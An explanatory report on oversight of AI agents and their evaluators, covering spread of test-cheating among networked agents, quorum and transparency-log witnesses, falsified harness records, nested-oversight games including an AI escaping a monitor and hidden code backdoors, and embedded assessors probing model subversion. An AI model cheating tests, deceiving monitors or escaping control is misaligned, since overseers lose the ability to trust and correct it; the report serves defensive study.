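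Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer checked the submissions and approved only one cheat out of 172. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too. The next agent could still see in the record how to pass the test. An evaluator's explanation of exactly how a supplier disguised a false invoice could have the same effect if the payment agent reads it.

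Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the spread depended heavily on the task. In the networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Shortcuts in evaluation might spread in the same way, though nobody has shown that they do. Suppose one AI judge approves invoices without opening the receiving report, and the shared record marks its approvals as accepted. Other judges could learn from the record that the company tolerates the shortcut, even if their instructions forbid it.

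Connected agents can also warn one another. In the networks, messages from honest agents about the faulty test held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. Timing made a large difference in a separate experiment with small teams. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't say whether the cheat had succeeded, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted.

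## How many witnesses are needed when some may lie?

A dishonest evaluator can do more harm than a careless one because it can choose which cases to get wrong and agree on a story with other evaluators. A supplier might bribe a warehouse worker to report 100 chairs, or a hacker might take over the server that stores the invoice agent's records. Past error rates don't help much here because a worker may have an excellent record before taking a bribe.

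Computer scientists usually assume that at most f witnesses are dishonest, that the dishonest ones cooperate and do whatever causes the most harm, and that nobody knows who they are. They then work out how many witnesses are needed to establish the truth anyway.

### Counting the liars

Suppose several people count the chairs and at most f of them are lying. If f+1 people report the same number, at least one of them is honest, so the number is right. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) applies this rule to computers that store copies of the same data. A reader accepts a value only if at least f+1 computers return it.

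The company also needs enough witnesses for the true number to get f+1 reports. If only two people counted, and one says 90 while the other says 100, the company can't tell who is lying. With a third, the two honest people both report 90 and only the liar reports 100. If there are f liars, the company therefore needs f+1 honest witnesses, for a total of 2f+1.

Even that isn't enough if the honest witnesses can see different records. Suppose a software firm runs the invoice agent and keeps the record of its payments, and three outside witnesses confirm what the record contains. The firm shows one honest witness a record with a $10,800 payment and the other a record with a $12,000 payment, and each confirms what they saw. The third witness is dishonest and confirms both versions. Each version now has two confirmations out of three, so the firm can give one to the company and the other to the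 company's auditor.

A fourth witness prevents this if everyone insists on three confirmations. If the firm shows one version to two of the honest witnesses and another to the third, and the liar confirms both, the first version has three confirmations and the second only two. In general, it takes more than 3f witnesses to withstand f liars when the reporting party can show different people different things, which *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) calls *equivocation*.

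| Situation | Witnesses needed | With one liar |
|---|---|---|
| All honest witnesses saw the same event | 2f+1 | 3 |
| The reporting party can show them different records | 3f+1 | 4 |
| Honest witnesses may hold outdated copies of unsigned data | 4f+1 | 5 |

The last row comes from Malkhi and Reiter. With five computers and one liar, every update and every lookup must reach four computers. Any lookup therefore reaches at least three of the computers that received the latest update. At least two of those three are honest and up to date, which satisfies the f+1 rule.

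### How witnesses sign a log

The best-developed defence against equivocation is the *transparency log*, a public list to which the operator can add entries but from which it shouldn't be able to remove or change any. Browsers use such logs to expose fake website certificates, and software developers use them to expose fake updates. Syta and colleagues proposed that witnesses countersign, or *cosign*, a log's state before anyone relies on it. Under the current *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, this works as follows:

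1. The log operator adds new entries and publishes a *checkpoint*. This contains the number of entries and a hash, a short code calculated from all of them, which changes if any entry changes. The operator signs the checkpoint.
2. The operator sends the checkpoint to each witness, along with a short mathematical proof that the new log begins with all the old entries, unaltered and in the same order.
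3. The witness checks the operator's signature. It also checks that the proof starts from the last checkpoint it cosigned for that log, and that the proof is valid. If any check fails, it refuses to sign.
4. If everything is in order, the witness saves the new checkpoint, then cosigns it with the current time.
5. A user who receives an entry also receives a proof that it is in the log, plus the witnesses' signatures. The user accepts the entry only if a *quorum*, meaning enough of the witnesses the user trusts, has signed.

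Suppose entry 501 records the $12,000 payment for the chairs. If the operator later changes the amount to $10,800, the hash changes, and no valid proof can connect the new log to the checkpoint the witnesses already signed. A witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint for each log, so one small server can handle many logs.

A single honest witness can confirm that the log it sees only grows, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out. But the operator could keep two logs that are identical up to entry 500 and differ afterwards, and always send one to half the witnesses and the other to the rest. Every honest witness would see a log that grows properly, so only the quorum protects users from this trick.

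Signing in advance has a large advantage over checking afterwards because the cosignatures arrive with the entry, so the user can check them offline. To check afterwards, the user has to contact other people and compare copies of the log, and an attacker who controls the user's internet connection can block the attempt. But signing in advance requires the operator to contact the witnesses before publishing, which is too slow to do separately for every action of a busy agent. Operators can batch the entries instead. Syta and colleagues built a timestamping service that signed a batch every ten seconds, and in their tests a group of 8,000 witnesses took about two seconds to sign.

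### How large the quorum has to be

Suppose a log has n witnesses and users require k signatures. Dishonest witnesses can attack by refusing to sign anything or by signing two conflicting records.

To keep working when dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, the log needs at least k honest witnesses, enough to form a quorum on their own, so at most n−k can be dishonest.

To get two conflicting records accepted, an attacker needs k signatures on each, or 2k in total. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2k−n of them must have signed both. An honest witness never does that. The attack is therefore impossible if 2k−n is greater than the number of dishonest witnesses:

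**2k − n > n − k, which means k > 2n/3**

With four witnesses, k has to be at least 3. Any two groups of three have at least two members in common, and at most one of those can be dishonest. With eight witnesses, k has to be at least 6. Any two groups of six share at least four members, of whom at most two can be dishonest.

Requiring a majority of five out of eight witnesses isn't necessarily safe, because two groups of five may share only two members. Niels Möller worked through this case on the mailing list of Sigsum, a free transparency-log project. If five witnesses are honest and three aren't, the attacker shows one record to two of the honest witnesses and a conflicting record to the other three. The three dishonest witnesses sign both, so one record gets five signatures and the other six, and users accept both. The attack also works with six honest witnesses, because the attacker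 can show each record to three of them and have the two dishonest witnesses sign both. It fails only when at least seven of the eight are honest.

The same reasoning gives the strengths and weaknesses of every quorum for eight witnesses.

| Signatures required | Refusals the log can survive | Dishonest signers it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | None, and an attacker can split eight honest witnesses |
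| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 |

A larger quorum gives better protection against conflicting records but makes it easier for a few witnesses to halt the log. Six is the smallest quorum that can tolerate as many dishonest signers as refusals. This trade-off differs from choosing a voting rule for honest but fallible evaluators, because an extra signature here doesn't make anyone's judgement more accurate.

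By the formula, a log with three witnesses needs all three signatures, and a log needs at least four witnesses before it can do without one signature. Some published rules are weaker. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) shows a test policy that requires two signatures out of three, for reliability, and gives three out of five as an example of a simple rule. Under either rule, two quorums may share only one witness, and if that witness is dishonest and works with the log operator, they could get two conflicting records accepted.

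Some users might accept that risk, because the attack leaves evidence. The dishonest witness's signature is on both records, so anyone who obtains both can prove what it did. But the victims have to compare their records first, and the attacker will try to prevent that.

### Witnesses who share an owner

The formula treats any group of f witnesses as equally likely to be the dishonest one. But a company that decides to cheat can make all its witnesses cheat, and a hacker who breaks into one server can probably break into others that run the same software. Malkhi and Reiter replace the number f with a list of groups whose members may all fail together. They assume that all the dishonest witnesses belong to the same listed group, though they don't know which. A report is then trustworthy if no single group on the list contains all the witnesses who support it.

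Suppose five witnesses report on the delivery of the chairs. Witnesses A, B and C belong to the same parent company, while D and E are independent of it and of each other. The groups are therefore {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}.

| Who reports it | Chairs | Majority rule | Group rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100 | Accept | Reject, because one owner could have told all three to lie |
| D and E | 90 | Reject | Accept, because no single group contains both |

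The two independent witnesses outweigh the three that share an owner. If the list is right, at least one of D and E is honest, so 90 is the true number.

Signatures on a log can follow a similar rule. Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into groups, such as regions of the world, and setting one threshold within each group and another for the number of groups. In the example, an owner's support could count once most of its witnesses have signed. The five witnesses then count as three, and since a log with three witnesses needs all of them to sign, any one owner could block it. Adding a witness from a new owner would help, unlike adding a fourth from the parent company.

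Existing networks have this problem. Sigsum's first policy for real use, which the file-encryption tool age has adopted, relies on witnesses run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, which Rudberg acknowledges have the same parent company. If the parent were dishonest, no quorum of the three would protect users. Another network consists of 15 devices that custodians keep in different places, but transparency.dev counts them as one "reputational unit" because Google's TrustFabric team operates the network.

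More operators are joining, though many of their witnesses aren't yet ready for serious use. Google runs development and staging witnesses and is preparing one for production. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another trial service, and IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists both testing and staging witnesses. A user who groups witnesses by owner alone can overlook flaws they share through common software. IPng's witnesses, for example, run Omniwitness, which Google's team developed and also used as a basis for the 15 devices.

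Someone also has to decide who may become a witness, because otherwise an attacker could register a thousand witnesses under different names and form a quorum alone. Syta and colleagues therefore expect a log's operator to choose its witnesses, so it is important for users to check who the witnesses are.

### Who writes the record of an agent's actions

Interest in applying these methods to AI agents is growing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, and that companies protect agents' logs from tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring such logs on a blockchain.

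However, most agents' records have only one writer. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents. In every one, the only writer was the *harness*, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls. A record with a single writer would get a low grade on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose for audits.

Protecting a record against later changes doesn't help if the harness writes something false to begin with. Dai and colleagues modified a harness to leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The harness also chained its entries with hashes so that any later edit would show. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

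Adding readers doesn't solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records. One AI model detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the original records, while another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. All these readers had the same altered record and little to compare it with.

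Adding a second writer made a large difference. The researchers kept a separate ledger of every message between the harness and the model and every program that ran. A simple program compared this ledger with the harness's record. In tests with rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and found no invented text in 84 unaltered records. It correctly reported missing messages in 15 of those records, where one widely used harness had failed to record some of the model's tool calls. The tests covered short programming tasks, and the researchers assumed that whoever kept the ledger was honest.

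The company that hosts the model can act as a third witness. Dai and colleagues retrieved its copies of all 708 model calls in those 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. If at most one of the three witnesses lies, two matching records should settle any dispute.

But this works only if the witnesses saw the event itself. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a passed one before the result reached the model. The harness's record and the ledger of messages then contained the same false result, and the host's copy would have too, because all three depended on what the harness sent. The ledger's separate list of programs exposed the lie in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change, because it showed that the test had ended with an error.

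### Receipts from the other side

A bank knows what it paid without having to trust the agent. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service an agent uses should sign a receipt for what the agent asked it to do. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a log that witnesses cosign. The bank would sign a receipt for $12,000. The firm that runs the agent doesn't have the bank's signing key, so it couldn't replace that receipt with one for $10,800.

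The design requires at least one honest service. An agent that avoids the participating services leaves no receipts, and a log operator could return only ten of twenty genuine receipts, all of which would pass every check. The main obstacle is that services have no particular reason to take part. Creating a receipt took less than a millisecond of computing, yet Figuera reported in May 2026 that no service had adopted the system.

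*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes collecting the evidence before the agent acts. The agent couldn't make the payment itself. It would have to gather signed statements from separate sources and take them to a control system, which would approve the action only if every required statement was genuine, recent and specific to that action. For the invoice, the warehouse system might sign the number of chairs, the purchasing system the price, and the supplier register the bank account.

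Three sources sign, but each fact has only one witness. A hacker who controls the warehouse system can certify 100 chairs, and the other two signatures offer no protection. Under the 2f+1 rule, withstanding one liar would take three independent counts of the chairs. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the control system verifies who signed a statement, not whether it is true.

### Complete records and good decisions

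Witnesses to a log don't check whether it is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three e-mails with attachments, but the law firm's mail server shows four. The log still passes every check. The agent may have sent the fourth e-mail without recording it, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

Zhao proves that signatures and outside checkpoints can't close this gap if they cover only the entries that the agent's operator submits. An omitted payment changes none of those entries, so the witnesses, however many there are, sign exactly what they would have signed if the payment had never happened. To show that the invoice agent made no unapproved payments, the company needs a record from a party that every payment must pass through, such as the bank. Disproving the claim is easier, since it takes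 only one confirmed payment that is missing from a complete list of approvals.

A system independent of the agent needs to keep the record of approvals. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window records that a user clicked to confirm an e-mail, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The click shows only that someone using the account confirmed something. Similarly, if the invoice agent records that the clerk approved $12,000, the company should be able to find the same amount in an approval system that the agent can't edit.

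Even a complete record may describe a bad decision. According to *tlog cosignature*, a witness signs to state that it has verified a checkpoint's consistency. Transparency.dev explains that witnesses ignore what the entries contain, so the same witness can serve logs of software, certificates or payments. If the agent pays $12,000 for 90 chairs and the log records the payment correctly, every honest witness will sign. The signatures stop the operator from showing the company one amount and its auditor another, but an evaluator still has to compare the payment with the receiving report.

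## Who checks the evaluators, and who is responsible when there are many?

The evaluator who compares a payment with the receiving report may be mistaken, careless or corrupt. One remedy is *layered oversight*, in which a second evaluator checks the one that checks the agent. The clerk might review the AI judge's verdicts, and the finance manager might review the clerk's decisions. But the number of layers is limited, so nobody checks the evaluator at the top.

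### When another layer helps

Layers are especially tempting when an agent is more capable than anyone available to check it. A trusted but weak AI model could check a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it is then trusted to check an even stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested oversight and estimate how often it would work.

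They had language models play four games, each between an evaluator and an opponent trying to get past it:

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which side is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the result.

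The researchers rated the players on chess's Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games out of 11. For each game, they then calculated the chance that nested oversight, with the best number of layers, would succeed against a model whose general ability was 400 points above the first trusted evaluator's.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
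| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Even the figure for Debate is poor, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

In a panel where one objection is enough, an added evaluator is another chance to catch a fault. In nested oversight, every layer has to succeed, so an added layer is another chance to fail. Its advantage is that each evaluator faces an opponent closer to its own ability. In the simplest case, where skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides, the chance of success with n layers is:

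**[1/(1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n**

Here D is the total gap in ability, and A is the evaluator's advantage, in Elo points, over an opponent of equal ability. The table applies this to a gap of 400 points.

| Layers | Game favours the evaluator by 400 points | Game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

A second layer helps in the first game, but a third and fourth do harm. In the second game, every added layer makes success less likely. A company should therefore find out whether checking is easier than cheating before it adds layers.

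The answer varied between the games. In Debate, judges improved with general ability, but debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from general ability than evaluators did, though mainly by writing more working backdoors rather than by hiding them better.

Engels and colleagues played only single-layer games. They calculated the success rates for several layers by assuming that the trends continue and that the layers succeed or fail independently. The layers may not be independent, since Bisconti and colleagues point out that supervising models can inherit the biases of the models they supervise, because both are built in the same way. The models in the games were also told to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently. The percentages are too uncertain to use as forecasts, but the lesson about when to stop adding layers doesn't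 depend on them.

### Testing an evaluator without knowing every answer

A company can check an evaluator without adding a permanent layer above it. One method is to plant faults, as in the earlier estimate of a panel's coverage. If the clerk misses 20 of 100 planted invoices, the miss rate on faults of that kind is about 20%, give or take 8 percentage points. The company has to cancel those 20 payments before they go out.

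The clerk must not be able to tell which invoices are fake. This may be hard to arrange with AI judges. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of evaluation affects how they behave. A judge that recognises a planted invoice might examine it more carefully than a real one.

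An accountant can also repeat the check on a random sample of real payments, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The sample has to include payments the evaluator approved, because those are the ones that could contain faults it missed. Repeat checks can reveal faults nobody thought to plant, but they need large samples when faults are rare. In the earlier example, 10 of the 941 payments the evaluator approved were faulty. An accountant who rechecked 100 of the 941 would have about a one in three chance of finding none of the 10.

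If nobody can supply a trusted answer, the company can compare evaluators with one another, which economists call *peer prediction*. It can pay two evaluators $1 each time they agree about the same invoice, and deduct $1 each time one evaluator's verdict on an invoice matches the other's verdict on a different, randomly chosen invoice. The deduction is needed because evaluators paid only for agreement could both approve everything. With it, blind approval earns nothing, because the payments and deductions cancel out.

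Suppose half the invoices in a batch are faulty, and an evaluator who checks properly is right 80% of the time. Two such evaluators with independent errors are both right on 64% of invoices and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%.

| What the evaluators do | Agree on the same invoice | Agree on different invoices | Pay for each, per 100 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check properly | 68% | 50% | $18 |
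| One checks, the other approves everything | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Both approve everything | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Both reject every odd-numbered invoice | 100% | 50% | $50 |

The last row shows the method's weakness. Two evaluators who follow the same meaningless rule earn more than two who do the work. This can happen without collusion, because two AI judges with the same bias would also agree more often than the facts justify. Peer prediction can expose an evaluator that isn't trying, but it rewards correlated errors, so a company that uses it with AI judges still needs some planted cases or repeat checks.

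### The auditors of Gujarat

A large field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested repeat checks together with changes to who chose and paid the evaluators. Certain polluting factories in the state must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factories chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor known for strictness could lose business. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

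Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a study of 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
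- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of the other plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the old and new arrangements. The table shows the share of readings for one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, that fell just within the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

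| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for this pollutant, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

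Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Repeat checks would be a weak incentive if factories could still hire lenient auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the work. They found evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped further in the second year, but that comparison was not randomised.

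The 20% rate shows how a modest number of repeat checks can deter cheating. An auditor who invents one reading has an 80% chance of escaping a repeat check, but an auditor who invents ten has only about an 11% chance that none of them is checked (0.8^10), if the checks are independent. The colleges could also be more honest than the auditors they checked, because they never audited these plants themselves and had no customers to lose.

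Auditors in Gujarat had filed false reports even though the state already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and inaccurate auditors could lose their licences. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists staff rotation among the ways to stop overseers from adopting the views of those they oversee. The Gujarat case suggests that rotation does little while the audited party still picks and pays the next auditor.

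Idowu and colleagues describe equivalents of a lost fee for AI agents, such as a lower reward in training, less access to tools or exclusion from the system. They also point out that a developer can erase a penalised model's record by releasing a slightly altered version, a problem that doesn't arise with human auditors. A company that keeps scores for its AI judges should therefore test each new version before trusting it.

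### When more checking makes things less safe

The auditors in Gujarat knew that a second reading could expose them. But a clerk who knows that an AI judge will check the invoice next may assume that the judge will catch anything the clerk misses.

Sagan (2004) warned of such effects in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, when the United States was rushing to add guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argued that extra guards could make a site less secure in three ways, each with a counterpart in checking an agent's payments.

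The first is shared failure, where an added part can bring down the whole system instead of backing it up. If every evaluator can change the payment records, each new one is another person a thief could bribe. If each evaluator has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one of ten is corrupt is nearly 10%. Letting evaluators read the records but not change them would remove most of this risk.

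People may also put in less effort because they expect others to do the work, and this can cancel the benefit of a second evaluator. Suppose a clerk working alone misses 10% of faults. If a second evaluator is added and the two make independent errors, the pair does worse than the clerk alone only once each misses more than about 32%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.44, as in Kohli's panel of AI judges, that threshold falls to about 18%.

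Finally, a company that feels safer may take greater risks. It might raise the agent's payment limit from $10,000 to $100,000 because two evaluators now check every invoice. If the second evaluator halves the share of faults that get through, but each of those faults costs ten times as much, the expected loss is five times as large.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with a growing number of guards. Shared failures made the system less secure as guards were added, and reduced effort by the guards made this worse. Greater risk-taking did not cause extra guards to reduce security. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, which started from Sagan's. Neither Sagan nor Ghaffarzadegan measured how much less carefully people check when another check follows, or showed that adding guards usually does harm.

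A company can measure the slackening. On randomly chosen days, it could tell the clerk that an AI judge will review every approval, and on other days that the clerk's decision is final. If it plants the same number of faulty invoices on both kinds of day, the difference in the clerk's miss rate shows how much less careful the clerk is when a second check will follow. It could also tell the clerk that the judge's findings will count towards the clerk's record, which would make the second check more like the one in Gujarat.

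### Who could have stopped the payment?

Reduced effort is partly a problem of responsibility. If three evaluators approve $12,000 for 90 chairs, each can blame the other two. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) propose dealing with this when designing the system. They define an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point beforehand, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A system has *peer k-oversight* if, for every harm that can occur, at least k agents are responsible.

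Who is responsible depends on the voting rule. If three evaluators vote at the same time and the majority decides, none of them can be sure of stopping a payment. By this definition, nobody is responsible for the $12,000, even if all three approved it. If one objection is enough to stop a payment, each of them could have prevented the loss, so the system has 3-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov discuss a similar majority vote and accept that most people would hold all three voters responsible. Other definitions cover that kind of blame, but they don't fit decisions that agents make in sequence, which the paper is about.

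The same problem can arise without a vote. In the paper's main example, three factories stand beside three lakes, and each must dump a load of waste into one of two lakes. Two loads in one lake kill its fish. The factories choose in order:

1. Factory 1 can use lake A or B. It chooses A.
2. Factory 2 can use lake B or C. It chooses C.
3. Factory 3 can use lake C or A. Both already hold a load, so fish will die whatever it does.

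No factory alone could have guaranteed a safe outcome. Even if factory 2 had chosen B, factory 3 could still have chosen A. Mohsen and Naumov call this a *responsibility gap*. The gap closes if one company controls factories 2 and 3, because that company can always keep the three loads apart.

This complicates the accountants' advice to divide duties among several people. If a company divides a decision so finely that each evaluator controls only a small part, it may leave nobody able to prevent a bad outcome. It can avoid this by requiring at least two people to release a payment but letting any one of several people stop it.

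Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions among agents achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. They illustrate this with six factories, where it takes four loads to kill the fish in a lake. Three AI agents that control two factories each provide 2-oversight, but so do two agents that control three each. The paper also gives an efficient method for finding such a division or showing that none exists. A system with 2-oversight can withstand one rogue agent, because another agent always has the power to prevent the harm. Withstanding k rogue agents that work together requires (k+1)-oversight.

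However, an evaluator can have the power to prevent harm without being able to notice it. An evaluator that can veto any payment can always prevent bad ones by vetoing everything. The definition requires only that such a strategy exist, not that the evaluator have any reason to use it. Three copies of one AI judge, each with a veto, would provide 3-oversight even if all three misread the receiving report in the same way. The theorem therefore gives the number of agents that need the power to stop a payment, but not the number of evaluators needed to discover that only 90 chairs arrived.

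### Outside assessors at AI companies

The question of who checks the evaluators also arises on a larger scale, because AI companies test their own models before releasing them. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside organisations examine this testing from inside the companies' offices.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have "employee-like access". Anthropic has given the team's six members company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

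| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | METR; SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators, with less access | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for METR | On site, within limits agreed with each assessor |
| Scope | The risks of building Anthropic's models | Alignment (whether models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring |
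| Publication | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Assessors publish their results; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a direct form of layered oversight, in which Transluce spends six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

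OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but calls the partners credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

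Wide access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least tell how much they have to take on trust. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

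The four assessors don't all check everything. Apollo Research and Transluce will both look at whether OpenAI's tests reveal bad behaviour, so that question may get a second opinion. Only Apollo Research has announced plans to study whether training encourages subversion, so that question may have a single evaluator. METR works at both companies, which lets it compare them, but a flaw in its methods could affect both assessments.

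Compared with the reforms in Gujarat, the two programmes have made more progress on access than on independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But each company still chose its own assessors and can redact what they publish. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned the auditors, and the reports went to the regulator. The assessors' announced rights are also limited to examining and publishing, so the company still decides whether to release a model. An assessor might notice a danger that everyone else had missed and have no power to prevent it.

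## When is another evaluator worth calling, and what if they disagree?

The voting rule determines whether a single objection can stop a payment. Suppose three independent evaluators check the invoice agent's payments. Each misses 10% of the faulty payments and flags 5% of the sound ones. The company could stop a payment when any one of them objects, when a majority object, or only when all three do.

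| Rule | Faulty payments missed | Sound payments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any one objection | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must object | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Acting on any one objection reduces misses but adds false alarms, and requiring every evaluator to object does the reverse, as in the earlier example with two evaluators. The majority rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than one evaluator.

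To choose between the rules, the company has to put a price on each kind of error. Suppose a missed fault costs $1,200, the price of the ten missing chairs, and a false alarm costs $20 in staff time. The table gives the cost for 1,000 payments, 50 of them faulty.

| Rule | Faults missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 5 | 48 | $6,950 |
| Any one objection | 0.05 | 135 | $2,770 |
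| Majority | 1.4 | 7 | $1,820 |
| All three must object | 13.6 | 0.1 | $16,260 |

The majority rule is the cheapest here. Stopping a payment whenever one evaluator objects becomes cheaper once a miss costs about 95 times as much as a false alarm, or roughly $1,900. The company could therefore use the majority rule for small invoices and let a single objection stop large ones. The break-even point depends on how common faults are, and if half the payments were faulty, it would fall to five times the cost of a false alarm.

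AI judges often fall short of these figures because they tend to be lenient about the same things. *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* (2025) used 14 models to check other models' outputs. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid outputs. Letting any four of the 14 reject an output raised this to 30.9%, while 95.5% of the valid outputs still passed. More than two-thirds of the invalid outputs still got through because fewer than four judges rejected them.

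When the judges are stronger, a smaller panel may be enough. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) formed every possible committee from six of the strongest models in its pool and had them review 492 database queries, accepting a query only if every member approved. Two or three judges were enough to filter out a substantial share of the incorrect queries while passing most of the correct ones. But requiring unanimous approval doesn't always work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) collected 16 AI judgments of each solution and tried rejecting any solution that received a negative one. This did better than a single judgment in some settings. In many others it wasn't feasible, and the researchers had to substitute a rule that passes everything.

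### What one more verdict is worth

The company can use the same prices to decide when to stop adding evaluators. Suppose one evaluator has approved a payment, and a second could stop it by objecting. After the first approval, the chance of a fault is about 0.55%. If the second evaluator catches 90% of those faults, it saves an average of $5.95 per payment. Its false alarms cost about $1, so the company should call it if its fee is below about $5. If it catches only half of the faults the first one missed, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.44, the most the company should pay for it is a little over $2.

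After two independent approvals, the chance of a fault is 0.06%. A third evaluator with the same power would save $0.63 per payment and cost $1 in false alarms, so it would lose money even if it were free to run. If a missed fault cost $12,000 instead of $1,200, the third evaluator would be worth about $5 per payment.

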